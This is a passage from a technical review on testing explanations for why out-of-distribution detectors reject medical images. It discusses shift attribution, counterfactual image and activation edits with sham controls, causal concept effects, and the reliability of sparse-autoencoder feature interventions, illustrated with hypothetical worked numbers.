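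The comparison favours the SAE method in two ways. First, XGBoost was trained on failure labels, while the confidence scores were not. Ma and colleagues tried different layers, SAE sizes and classifiers, but did not give XGBoost the raw activations or the confidence scores as inputs, so the gain might come largely from the labels and little from the concepts. Second, the confidence scores are weak baselines. The best method in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) measured how closely the outlines from several networks agreed. Ma and colleagues considered only methods that work with a single frozen model, as a hospital would receive it from a vendor.

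Features from all six layers gave an F1 score of 63.5 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The deepest two layers alone gave 57.6, and the earliest two gave 44.5. The early layers were less useful alone but still seem to have contributed to the combined score.

The explanations' value to a clinician is less clear. The most important features mainly tracked tumours, along with the edge of the gland and the area outside it. Ma and colleagues named features by their overlap with annotated structures, and two radiologists agreed with every name they were shown. But some of the most predictive features had no recognisable meaning. When a model misses a tumour, a weak "tumour" feature is little more than a description of the mistake, and it does not show whether low contrast, motion or an unusual tumour caused it.

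Ma and colleagues say that their method captures "concept occurrence rather than causal relationships". A feature may be weak whenever the outline is bad, without its weakness contributing to the bad outline. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) sets a stricter condition for aircraft, rejecting an input when it lacks the internal features that the model's output has been shown to rely on. A medical version would need evidence that the model's output relies on a feature before using its absence as a reason for rejection.

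### Dividing a performance drop among shifts

When several things change at a new site, a hospital may want to know how much of the extra error each one explains. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) calculates this with Shapley values, which Choi and colleagues also use to rank concepts. The method considers the parts of the data distribution that may have changed, measures how the task model's performance changes when only some of them change, and uses these measurements to divide the total change in performance among the parts.

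The classifier's error rate is 10% on scanner A and 18.8% on B, a rise of 8.8 percentage points. If B's images have lower contrast and its patients have denser breasts, Zhang and colleagues' method would estimate the error rate under each change alone, for instance 12% with lower contrast and 15% with denser breasts. Contrast then adds 2.0 points if it changes first and 3.8 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 2.9. Density adds 5.0 or 6.8 points, so its share is 5.9. The two shares add up to the 8.8-point rise.

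Nobody has images in which only the contrast changed, so the method reweights the images from A. It trains a classifier to tell the two sites apart and uses the classifier's probabilities to give more weight to images from A that resemble B's in contrast. The weighted error rate estimates what the error rate would be if only the contrast had shifted.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from patient records. They trained it on records from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients, and tested it on records from the South. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the increase by 36.6%, which supports the attribution, although the researchers had created much of the age difference themselves.

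A decomposition of the accuracy lost between hospitals in Camelyon17 attributed most of the loss to the images and the rest to the relation between images and labels. This agrees with the evidence from *WILDS* that staining matters, but the decomposition treated the image as a single factor, so it could not separate the effect of the stain from that of the scanner or the patients. Separating them would require measuring each property in every image and treating each as its own factor.

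The method also needs a causal diagram, because the same data can support different attributions. If disease causes the appearance of the image, a change in prevalence may fully explain the data, but if the causal direction is reversed, the same data would be attributed to a change in the images. Zhang and colleagues assume that the diagram is known and that every relevant variable has been recorded. Neither is likely to be fully true for medical images from several hospitals.

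Their remaining assumption, that everything found at the new site also occurs at the old one, is the most problematic for rejected images. If some of B's images have lower contrast than any image from A, no reweighting of A's images can show how the classifier would behave on them. The method is therefore least able to measure the effect of low contrast on the images that differ most from the training data.

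## Changing the image to test the stated cause

Editing images tests a stated cause more directly than reweighting them. In a counterfactual edit, a tester changes one property of an image and holds the rest as constant as possible. For example, the tester might take a rejected image from scanner B, raise its contrast to the level of scanner A's images, and run the detector again. If low contrast caused the rejection, the score should fall.

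### Correcting the contrast of 240 mammograms

The effect of an edit is the detector's score after the edit minus its score before. A higher score means the image is less like the training data, so correcting a property that caused a rejection should produce a negative effect.

Editing an image usually changes more than the named property. Stretching the contrast of a mammogram also amplifies its noise, for example, and the detector may respond to that. The tester therefore needs a sham edit, a control edit of similar size that leaves contrast alone. Suppose the pixels in an image have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels. Raising it to 30 moves a typical pixel by 10 levels. Adding 10 levels to every pixel is an edit of the same size, but it leaves the standard deviation at 20. The part of the effect that belongs to contrast is

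(corrected − original) − (sham − original) = corrected − sham

If an image scores 14 originally, 9 with its contrast corrected and 13 after the sham edit, contrast accounts for 4 points of the 5-point drop, and the act of editing accounts for the other 1.

In the running example, the explanation ranked contrast first for 240 of the 400 rejected images from scanner B. Suppose a tester corrects the contrast of all 240 and the detector accepts 36 of them, but it also accepts 30 after the sham edit. The difference is only 6 images, so the result gives the explanations little support.

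The sham can change decisions without making images look more familiar on average. All 240 images start above the threshold, so only a drop in score can change a decision. If 60 of them score within 1 unit of the threshold, and the sham moves each score up or down by 1 at random, about 30 will drop below it.

That leaves a difference of six images, or 2.5% of the 240. The uncertainty depends on how many images passed after both edits. If 20 did, then 16 passed only with corrected contrast and 10 only after the sham, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 images. Correcting contrast therefore changed at most about 7% of these decisions beyond what the sham did. Even with normal contrast, 204 of the 240 images are still rejected. The explanations may still be correct in other respects. Scanner B does produce flatter images, the concept reader measured them correctly,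 and a radiologist can see the low contrast.

The tester should look at the scores as well as the decisions before ruling out contrast as a cause. Suppose a detector rejects images that score above 10. Low contrast and a text label each add 8 to one image's score, and the rest of the image adds 4, for a total of 20. Correcting the contrast lowers the score to 12, which is a large effect, but the detector still rejects the image because of the label.

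If a detector scores an image by its single most unusual feature, and the label is as unusual as the contrast, correcting the contrast won't change the score. The tester can solve this problem with the reverse edit, lowering the contrast of accepted images from scanner A to B's level and comparing the number of new rejections with the number after a sham edit. If lowering the contrast causes no more rejections than the sham, and correcting the contrast of B's images barely changed their average scores, then "low contrast" fails to explain what this detector responds to.

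### The causal concept effect

The same idea exists for classifiers. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

CaCE(*C*, *f*) = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

where *I* is an image and E is an average over images. The "do" means that someone sets the concept and leaves the other concepts alone, as opposed to picking out images that already have it. For a rejection, the detector's score takes the place of *f*. If *C* is low contrast, correcting the contrast moves an image from *C* = 1 to *C* = 0, so the causal concept effect is the average effect of the correction with its sign reversed.

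Goyal and colleagues show why testing a cause requires intervening on the image. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures of a single coloured bar. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Switching a bar's colour didn't change its prediction, so the true effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, the concept-vector method that did fairly well on Adebayo and colleagues' planted tags, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

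They then varied how strongly colour and direction went together:

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Comparing existing images | TCAV | Generated pairs | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The third column compares the classifier's outputs on red bars with its outputs on green ones, without changing any images. This comparison overstated the effect of colour every time, and it is similar to a tester comparing images from scanners A and B.

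The last two columns come from a generative model used in place of a perfect edit. "Generated pairs" are two new images that differ only in colour, and they gave estimates close to the true effect. "Edited images" are existing images redrawn in the other colour. They missed about half of the effect in the second row and about nine-tenths of it in the third, although they did about as well as the generated pairs on coloured handwritten digits. Explaining a particular rejection requires starting from the rejected image, and so using the less reliable method. A small measured effect may therefore mean that the concept hardly matters, or that the edit was too weak.

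Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to change something that must affect the output and confirm that it does. The second, which is similar to the sham edit, is to "change" a concept that cannot matter and confirm that the measured effect is close to zero. When they did this with random labels assigned to digit images, the effect was 0.003. Failing either check casts doubt on the estimate, but passing both doesn't prove it correct.

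### Ink, colour charts and darkened hearts

The largest set of image edits aimed at OOD detectors comes from Anthony and colleagues, whose ink results appear above. They claim that detectors find an unfamiliar object more easily when it looks like the part of the image the task model relies on. They call this the "invisible gorilla effect", after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

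The researchers tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of factory products. For the skin photographs, they trained classifiers on images without ink, rulers or colour charts (the coloured patches that photographers place beside a lesion), then tested the detectors on images with ink or charts. They had labelled the colours of these objects by hand as part of annotating 11,355 images, and called a colour "similar" if it was close to the average colour of a lesion.

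Most detectors did worse on the dissimilar colours. For the ink and charts together, the AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points out of 100 for methods that use the network's internal activations, and by 1.5 points for methods that use its output or second-to-last layer. Much of the larger drop came from the ink. For the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC fell by 13.3 points for ink and 1.3 for charts. Only 22 images had red ink and no other colour.

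Photographs with red charts might differ from photographs with blue ones in other ways, such as the clinic they came from. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts, shifting their average colour while keeping the texture. Red, orange and yellow charts became black, and green, blue, black and grey charts took on the colour of a lesion. These are AUROCs before and after the edit:

| Detector | Similar colours → black | Dissimilar colours → lesion colour |
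|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 → 0.938 | 0.954 → 0.961 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.575 → 0.553 | 0.554 → 0.617 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.913 → 0.859 | 0.906 → 0.890 |
| Residual | 0.931 → 0.672 | 0.926 → 0.699 |
| ReAct | 0.514 → 0.712 | 0.513 → 0.739 |

The first two detectors behave as predicted in both directions, but the last two, Residual and ReAct, do not. Recolouring made charts much harder for Residual to detect and much easier for ReAct, whichever colour the charts were given. If the charts are the same before and after, recolouring itself mattered far more for these two detectors than the choice of colour. A sham edit, such as changing a red chart to a slightly different red, would show how much of the change comes from the editing. The paper instead compares the two recoloured sets with each other. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts,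 but the two sets started out as different photographs.

The chest X-ray experiment changed the training images, so it is better evidence about the cause. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which is bright on an X-ray. Anthony and colleagues trained one group of networks on ordinary images and another on copies with the heart's brightness scaled by one-third. They then added a small square, covering 1% of the image, to the test images and varied its brightness. For networks trained on ordinary hearts, the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, with AUROC falling by 6.3% on average from very bright to very dark squares. For networks trained on darkened hearts, the trend reversed, with AUROC falling by 4.3% from dark to bright squares.

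Purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy and was hard to detect, and the correlation between lost accuracy and detection was only 0.39. The detectors' failures therefore can't be explained simply by the missed colours being harmless. Some detectors that work independently of the classifier also did worse on dissimilar colours. This counts slightly against the paper's explanation, because what the classifier relies on can't influence a detector that never uses it. Those detectors may be affected more by which colours are common in the training images.

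For detectors that do use the classifier's activations, the explanation is probably how they weight those activations. Colour varies a lot in skin photographs, so it tends to lie along directions in which the training activations vary widely (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to these directions, so a drastic change of colour can add less to the distance than a subtle change in something else.

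To remedy this, the researchers projected the five main directions of variation that best separated similar from dissimilar colours out of the activations before computing the score. They chose the directions using charts and tested the result on ink, where the gap narrowed for several activation-based methods but not all. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and heavy variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

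The size of the effect also depends on which layer of the network supplies the activations. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect with the Mahalanobis distance than black or purple ink. The published figures use the layer that worked best for each kind of object, but a hospital has to pick one layer in advance.

Anthony and colleagues did not test explanations, so applying their results to explanations is an inference. The explanation "ink is present" can be true of a rejected photograph and convince a dermatologist even though the score depends on the ink's colour. For example, if a photograph with red ink scores 12 against a threshold of 10, and erasing the ink lowers the score to 7, the explanation seems to be confirmed. But if recolouring the ink black lowers the score to 9, the detector would have accepted the same marking in black, and "red ink" is the better explanation.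 This matters because a dermatologist who has seen several photographs rejected for "ink" will probably assume that the system catches purple ink too.

### When a harmless edit changes the score

The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In machine learning, it means that a model gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found the effect in at least some cases for every anomaly detector it examined. Anomaly detectors do much the same job as OOD detectors and are usually used to find defects in manufactured objects.

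Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested one such explanation with an edit. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, adds up the squared differences between an image's pixels and those of its nearest training images. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted mostly the real defects and some background. When the researchers split the explanation into coarse and fine detail, they found that the background's share came mainly from the finest detail, which was largely noise.

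A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If noise makes each value differ from its neighbour's by 0.05, the squared differences add up to about 376. A scratch that covers 500 pixels and changes all three colour values of each by 0.5 adds about 375. The noise therefore contributes about as much to the score as the scratch, even though a viewer would notice the scratch.

Kauffmann and colleagues then replaced the system's crude method of shrinking images with one that smooths as it shrinks. This improved the images, but the share of defective objects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, because losing the fine detail lowered every image's score. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares patches using a deep network, also got worse, with its F1 score falling from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a blur before each detector removed most of the problem.

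When the stated cause is low contrast, a correction that also smooths the image could get it accepted regardless of its contrast. A sham edit that smooths the image by the same amount without correcting the contrast would reveal this.

The same study has a clinical example, although it involves a classifier rather than an OOD detector. PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, treated some COVID-19 X-rays as similar because they had text marks on them. A classifier built on its activations had a false positive rate of 14% overall, and 40% on the more varied of its two data sources. An OOD detector that used those activations could well have the same weakness. Erasing the text from rejected X-rays would be a simple test of this.

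### Ways to make the edit

Each way of editing an image can introduce changes of its own, so each needs a different sham.

| Edit | What else it can change | A suitable sham |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching pixel values | Noise, clipped highlights | Add the same noise without stretching |
| Copying pixels over an object | Seams, repeated texture | Cover an ordinary area of the same size |
| Harmonisation | Sharpness, anatomy, other traces of the scanner | Run only the preparatory steps |
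| Generative model | Fine detail, related findings | Run the model with no change requested |
| Rescanning | Everything the scanner affects | Rescan on the original machine |

**Pixel operations** are the easiest changes to inspect. Anthony and Kamnitsas removed the rulers and written annotations from all 478 of their affected images by covering them with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. They avoided a generative model because it might have added a new unfamiliar artefact or changed the correct diagnosis. The classifier diagnosed some images correctly only with the object present. The objects could also raise the classifier's confidence. If the detector uses maximum softmax probability, removing a ruler that raised confidence would make the image look less familiar, so the ruler can't be the reason the image was rejected.

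**Harmonisation** translates scans from different machines towards a common appearance. It changes many properties together, so it can test "this image looks like scanner B" but not "this image has low contrast". Its success is also hard to verify. The usual check is whether a classifier trained to recognise the hospital from the original scans fails on the harmonised ones. Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) tested this check on brain MRI from 17 sites in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*. Blurring alone cut such a classifier's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.07, about chance, but moved the scans' brightness values further from the target hospital's.

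HACA3, a published harmonisation network, cut the original classifier's accuracy to 0.25, though about half of that fall came from its preparatory steps, which correct uneven brightness and align the brain to a template. A new classifier trained on HACA3's output recognised the site with an accuracy of 0.75, so the output still contained much of the site information. Like the original classifier, an OOD detector is fixed before the images are harmonised, so if it starts accepting them, the edit may have removed the difference between scanners or only hidden it from the detector.

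*Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) compared three methods on people scanned at several sites, and classifiers could still identify the site with an accuracy of 0.42 to 0.78. Lowering that accuracy does not guarantee a better edit. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) warns that aggressive harmonisation can remove real biological differences along with those caused by the scanner.

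Generative models can make edits that simple pixel operations cannot, such as removing a disease. However, they learn which findings occur together and tend to change them together. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model asked to remove a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray might also remove the drain inserted to treat it. If a detector then accepted the image, nobody would know which of the two removals was responsible.

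One way to make a clean edit is to mark one area that must change and another that must stay the same, and let the editing model adjust the rest so that no visible border appears. When a collapsed lung was edited out but the drain was kept, a classifier still reported a collapsed lung because it had learned to rely on drains. Marking areas works for features that occupy separate parts of an image, so it would be little help with contrast, which affects the whole image.

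*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three checks on such models. Setting a property to the value it already has should leave the image unchanged (composition). Making a change and then undoing it should restore the original (reversibility). The edited image should also have the requested property (effectiveness). *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original image scores perfectly on the first two. A tester who skipped the effectiveness check would find that such a model's edits never changed a detector's score, and might conclude that no concept mattered. Checking effectiveness takes only a measurement when the edited property is image contrast, but it takes a person or another network when the edit removes a landmark.

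Edits based on concept vectors show how easily that third check can fail. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. They used those numbers to learn a concept vector for each finding, moved an image's numbers along that vector, and rebuilt the image. They then measured how well the area that changed most overlapped the boxes annotators had drawn around the finding, with 1 meaning perfect overlap.

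| Finding | Concept vector | Earlier method guided by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The method could make a heart look larger or smaller, but its edits often made no meaningful difference to smaller findings. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder rebuilds small details too poorly, and that a single direction can't represent a finding that appears in a different place in each patient. The vectors also varied with the data. For atelectasis, the average vectors from two hospital collections had a cosine similarity of 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. This is far closer than chance, but two testers with different collections would make noticeably different edits for the same finding.

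With any autoencoder, the score after the edit should be compared with the score of the same image rebuilt without the edit, because rebuilding alone blurs an image. D2Neighbors shows how much this blur can affect the score.

Some methods instead search for a version of the image that the detector accepts. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya et al., 2024) generates several such versions of each anomaly, and *AR-Pro* (2024) generates a "repaired" image and evaluates it with the detector. These methods are useful for suggesting causes nobody had thought of, but they are weak tests of "low contrast" because the search can change anything that lowers the score, and a person then has to name what changed. The contrast test is stricter because the tester chooses the edit before seeing its effect.

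**Rescanning** the same tissue avoids digital editing, and the paired acquisitions described earlier provide some of these images. It works best combined with an edit. Suppose the detector accepts a slide scanned on machine A but rejects the same slide scanned on machine B, even after the B scan's contrast is corrected. The scanner then caused the rejection, but contrast alone does not explain it. The next properties to correct would be sharpness, colour and noise, each with its own sham.

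## Changing concepts inside the network

Some concepts are hard to edit in an image. Making breast tissue less dense or restoring a missing landmark, for example, requires redrawing much of the image. A tester can instead leave the image unchanged and alter the concept's value in the network's activations.

Let *h* be the image's activation vector and *c* the concept's direction, scaled to length one. The concept's reading is the inner product *h*·*c*. If *m* is the average reading over the training images, the edit is

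*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*c* − *m*)*c*

The bracket is the difference between the reading and its typical value, and the formula removes that much of *c*. Readings along directions at right angles to *c* stay the same. The tester then recomputes the detector's score from *h*′, rerunning any later layers that the detector uses. If the detector also uses earlier layers, the edit does not change them, so the tester has to make it at an earlier layer.

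The formula comes from attempts to stop classifiers relying on artefacts. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) set an artefact's reading to its average over images without the artefact, and *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) applied the same step to skin photographs. Images without rulers are the natural reference for a ruler, but every image has some contrast, so the training average is a better reference for contrast. Setting the reading to zero could make the activations more unusual, because a typical reading may be far from zero.

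### A rejection in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two activations, which average (2, 1) over the training images. The detector scores an image by its squared distance from that average and rejects any score above 30. The direction for low contrast is *c* = (0.6, 0.8), so the typical reading along *c* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

A rejected image has *h* = (9, 2). Its score is 7² + 1² = 50, and its low-contrast reading is 5.4 + 1.6 = 7, which is 5 too high. The edit gives

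*h*′ = (9, 2) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, −2)

The new score is 4² + 3² = 25, so the detector accepts the image.

With this detector, a reset along *any* direction lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so the drop after the contrast edit is not by itself good evidence that low contrast caused the rejection. In two dimensions, a reset along a random direction removes half the squared distance on average, which here is 25 points, as much as the contrast edit removed. With 768 activations, a random reset would remove only 1/768 of the squared distance on average, so almost any unusual concept would look important by comparison.

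### Controls

Back in the running example, the explanation ranked low contrast first for 240 rejected images from scanner B. Suppose a tester edits their activations in several ways:

| Edit to the activations | Images then accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Low-contrast reading set to its typical value | 150 |
| Move of the same size in a random direction (average of 100) | 3 |
| Breast-density reading set to its typical value | 40 |
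| Text-label reading set to its typical value | 145 |

Random moves of the same size do not get images accepted. This is a weak control, because a random move usually takes an image further from the training average, while a reset brings it closer. Resetting other concepts is a harder test, and resetting the text label works about as well as resetting contrast. Either both properties contributed to the rejections, or their directions overlap.

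The tester should also try several intervention strengths. In the two-dimensional example, moving the reading halfway to its typical value gives a score of 31.25, so the detector still rejects the image. Moving it twice the distance to its typical value brings the score back to 50, and a tester who tried only that strength would conclude that contrast had no effect. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) found that, in language models, the way researchers set the strength changes how interventions compare.

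Researchers can also check whether the edited activations still resemble those of real images. Suppose contrast and density readings have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, and one image is 3 standard deviations high on both. Its Mahalanobis score is 9.5. Resetting only contrast to normal raises the score to 47, because training images almost never combine normal contrast with such a high density reading.

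*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that three common kinds of intervention, including ones that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), moved activations away from their natural distribution. For example, if real activations fill a circle of radius *r*, combining one coordinate from one point with the other coordinate from a second point can produce a vector 1.41*r* from the centre. This departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead testers if it activates a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use. An OOD detector is harder to test this way because it is designed to respond to unusual activations, so it may respond to ones the tester has created.

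The tester can measure the distance from each edited vector to the nearest activations of real images. Those images should include some from scanner B, because a rejected image may be unusual in other ways that the edit should not change. The tester shouldn't use the detector's own score as the measure, because then every edit that got an image accepted would pass.

Passing this check is still weak reassurance. Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had worked only because of these routes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from real activations identified these false successes with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, because they tended to lie closer to real activations than the genuine successes did.

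Liu and Chen got better results by checking units later in the network. They held each later unit within the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual units out of range. When only the combination of units was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. For a detector that uses a late layer, a tester could hold the units between the intervention and that layer within the ranges they show on accepted images.

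The problem may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range, but in Qwen2.5 the share was about 30% for one task and one restricted search method.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A concept was *necessary* for a rejection if resetting its reading for the rejected image makes the detector accept it. To test whether the concept is *sufficient*, the tester takes an accepted image, sets the concept's reading to a value typical of rejected images, and checks whether the detector now rejects it.

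The tests for necessity and sufficiency can give opposite answers about the same concept. If low contrast and a text label have directions at right angles, an image that is 5 units off in each scores 25 + 25 = 50, above the squared-distance detector's threshold of 30. Resetting either concept lowers the score to 25, so each concept is necessary for the rejection. Adding just one to a perfectly typical image also gives 25, so neither is sufficient. An image that is 6 units off in each direction scores 72. Resetting either concept leaves a score of 36, and so does adding either one to a perfectly typical image. Both scores are above the threshold, so each concept is sufficient and neither is necessary. A tester should therefore report both tests.

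When concepts are correlated, both the necessity and sufficiency tests can give misleading results. Suppose the contrast and label vectors have a cosine of 0.8, and an image is unusual only because it is 6 units off along the label direction. The overlap makes its contrast reading 4.8 units too high. Resetting contrast also removes 3.84 units of label, so if a detector's score is the squared label deviation, it falls from 36 to under 5. Contrast therefore passes the necessity test even though the image's contrast is normal. It can also pass the sufficiency test, because adding contrast shifts the image along the label direction.

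Erogullari and colleagues reduce overlap between concept vectors by training them together, with a penalty on the cosines between them. Adding the original "necktie" vector to a face in an image generator could also produce a moustache, but the vector trained with the penalty added only the necktie. The penalty has to be moderate, because a very large one would make the vectors orthogonal but no longer representative of their concepts. The researchers monitored how well each vector separated images with and without its concept, and found little loss.

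Suppressing a concept can lower a network's accuracy when the concept's direction overlaps with other image features. Bareeva and colleagues suppressed three artefacts (band-aids, skin markers and light reflections) in every skin photograph, even those without any. One network's accuracy on clean images fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. Pale skin and white patches also scored high on the "reflection" direction, so the edit removed information that the classifier may have needed. Suppressing artefacts only in images where a separate classifier detected them kept accuracy at 83.0%.

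Backup pathways cause the opposite error in a necessity test. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that several neurons can represent the same concept. If a detector can respond to low contrast through two directions and the tester resets one, the score may barely move. In Bareeva and colleagues' test with a reflection added to every photograph, suppression reduced the share of the classifier's relevance that fell on the artefacts from 23.9% to only 19.0% in the same network, and from 46.3% to 21.1% in another. Resetting several directions may catch a backup, but it also removes more unrelated information.

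Backup directions can also hide a sufficient cause. If the detector responds only when both directions are active, adding one of them to an accepted image will not change its response, even though a real low-contrast image would activate both.

### Why the push in CAPS is a different measurement

CAPS also changes activations, but it does so for every image, to calculate the score. It adds a vector of the predicted class's concepts to the image's activations, and the resulting rise in the class's output measures the network's *sensitivity* to more of those concepts. Chhetri and colleagues say rejected images show "concept nullity" and treat this as a mechanistic justification for the detector, but they did not restore the missing concepts to see whether the detector would still reject the images.

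The earlier worked example shows what such a test could add. Two images had nearly equal CAPS scores, but one had a cosine of 0.2 with its class's concepts and the other had 0.7, the same as the familiar image. Suppose CAPS rejects both.

If we add enough of the concept vector to bring the first image to 0.7 and rerun CAPS from the start with the original σ, the image's score falls from 0.50β/σ to about 0.08β/σ. The second image has nothing to restore, so it remains rejected. The first result still needs controls, because the edit also raises the image's cosine with the class weights from 0.5 to 0.7.

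### Flipping concepts in an added bottleneck

In the clinical study *Beyond Explanation* (October 2026), Thapa, Quest and colleagues edited named concepts instead of activations. They fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from a trained image model's activations to those of BioMedCLIP, a network trained on about 15 million medical images with text. BioMedCLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so they could score each ultrasound scan of an ovarian mass for 34 concepts, such as fluid in the abdomen or a solid component. A new classification head then made the diagnosis from those scores.

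When the head got a scan wrong, a greedy search looked for concept changes that would correct it:

1. Rank the concepts by how steeply the correct class's output changes with each one.
2. Take the top concept and try setting it to 0, then to 1.
3. If neither corrects the diagnosis, take the top two and try all four combinations, then the top three and all eight, up to a limit.
4. Stop at the first combination that gives the correct diagnosis.

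The paper calls the result a minimal set, but the search can miss a smaller one. Even if the fifth-ranked concept could correct the diagnosis alone, the search might stop earlier, after finding that the top two correct it together. The search also never checks whether a concept is present, so setting "fluid in the abdomen" to 1 may correct the diagnosis of a woman who has none.

Thapa and colleagues used the corrected concept scores as extra training data for the head and left the image model and the map frozen. On the out-of-distribution set of 644 ultrasound scans, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753, or about eight more correct scans, and the AUROC stayed at 0.839. If the new head corrected 20 diagnoses and got 12 previously correct ones wrong, for example, the 95% interval for the gain would run from −0.5 to 3 percentage points. The unchanged AUROC suggests that retraining mainly shifted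 the head's cut-off and didn't improve its ranking of the masses. On chest X-rays the gain was a little clearer, with accuracy rising from 57% to 59% and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.84. The paper doesn't compare this with retraining the head on the same images without concept changes, so the gains may not come from those changes.

A flip shows which concepts the *new head* uses, because the concept scores are that head's only input. The original model's final layer never receives those scores, so it may rely on different properties even if the two models agree on most scans. On the familiar test set, the original ensemble was right 89% of the time and the bottleneck model 85%.

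Changing a concept's value in the added bottleneck does not affect an OOD detector attached to the original model, because the detector calculates its score from the original activations or outputs. A tester could instead find a direction for the concept in the original network's activations, *h*. If the concept's score is the inner product of a phrase vector *t* with the mapped activations *Wh* + *b*, the direction in *h* that raises the score fastest is *W*ᵀ*t*. Scaled to length one, this direction can serve as *c* in the reset formula, with the same controls as any other direction.

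### How reliable are edits to SAE features?

Each SAE feature has its own direction, so SAE features seem convenient for this kind of test. Recent evidence from vision models is mixed, and it comes from general-purpose networks and everyday photographs, not clinical detectors.

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, so replacing *h* with an edited reconstruction changes the score even if the tester changes no features. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by keeping the original activations and adding only the change due to the chosen feature. Reconstruction quality still matters, because a poor reconstruction suggests that the features miss much of what is in the image. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) switches off its edits when the SAE reconstructs an image badly, which might happen often with rejected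 images.

The favourable results come from carefully chosen features. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed selected features in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. This improved performance on three tasks, including resistance to misleading words written on a picture, which is encouraging for X-rays that carry text labels. But only 1,322 of the 12,000 features they sampled (11%) were steerable, meaning that changing them had a strong and focused effect on the output.

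A feature with a clear meaning may have little effect. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 65,536 CLIP features on both qualities and divided them at the averages:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low interpretability** | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| **High interpretability** | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 49% of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 41% of the others, so whether a person can name a feature is a weak predictor of whether editing it will have any effect. These percentages depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose and on their test, which set one feature in a blank white image and checked the single word that a language model produced. The sparse autoencoder also had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists derived from ImageNet, the photo dataset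 it was trained on.

Choosing features by an interpretability score is also risky. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared standard measures for vision SAEs with a score validated in the team's own user study. The standard measures did not correlate with that score or with one another.

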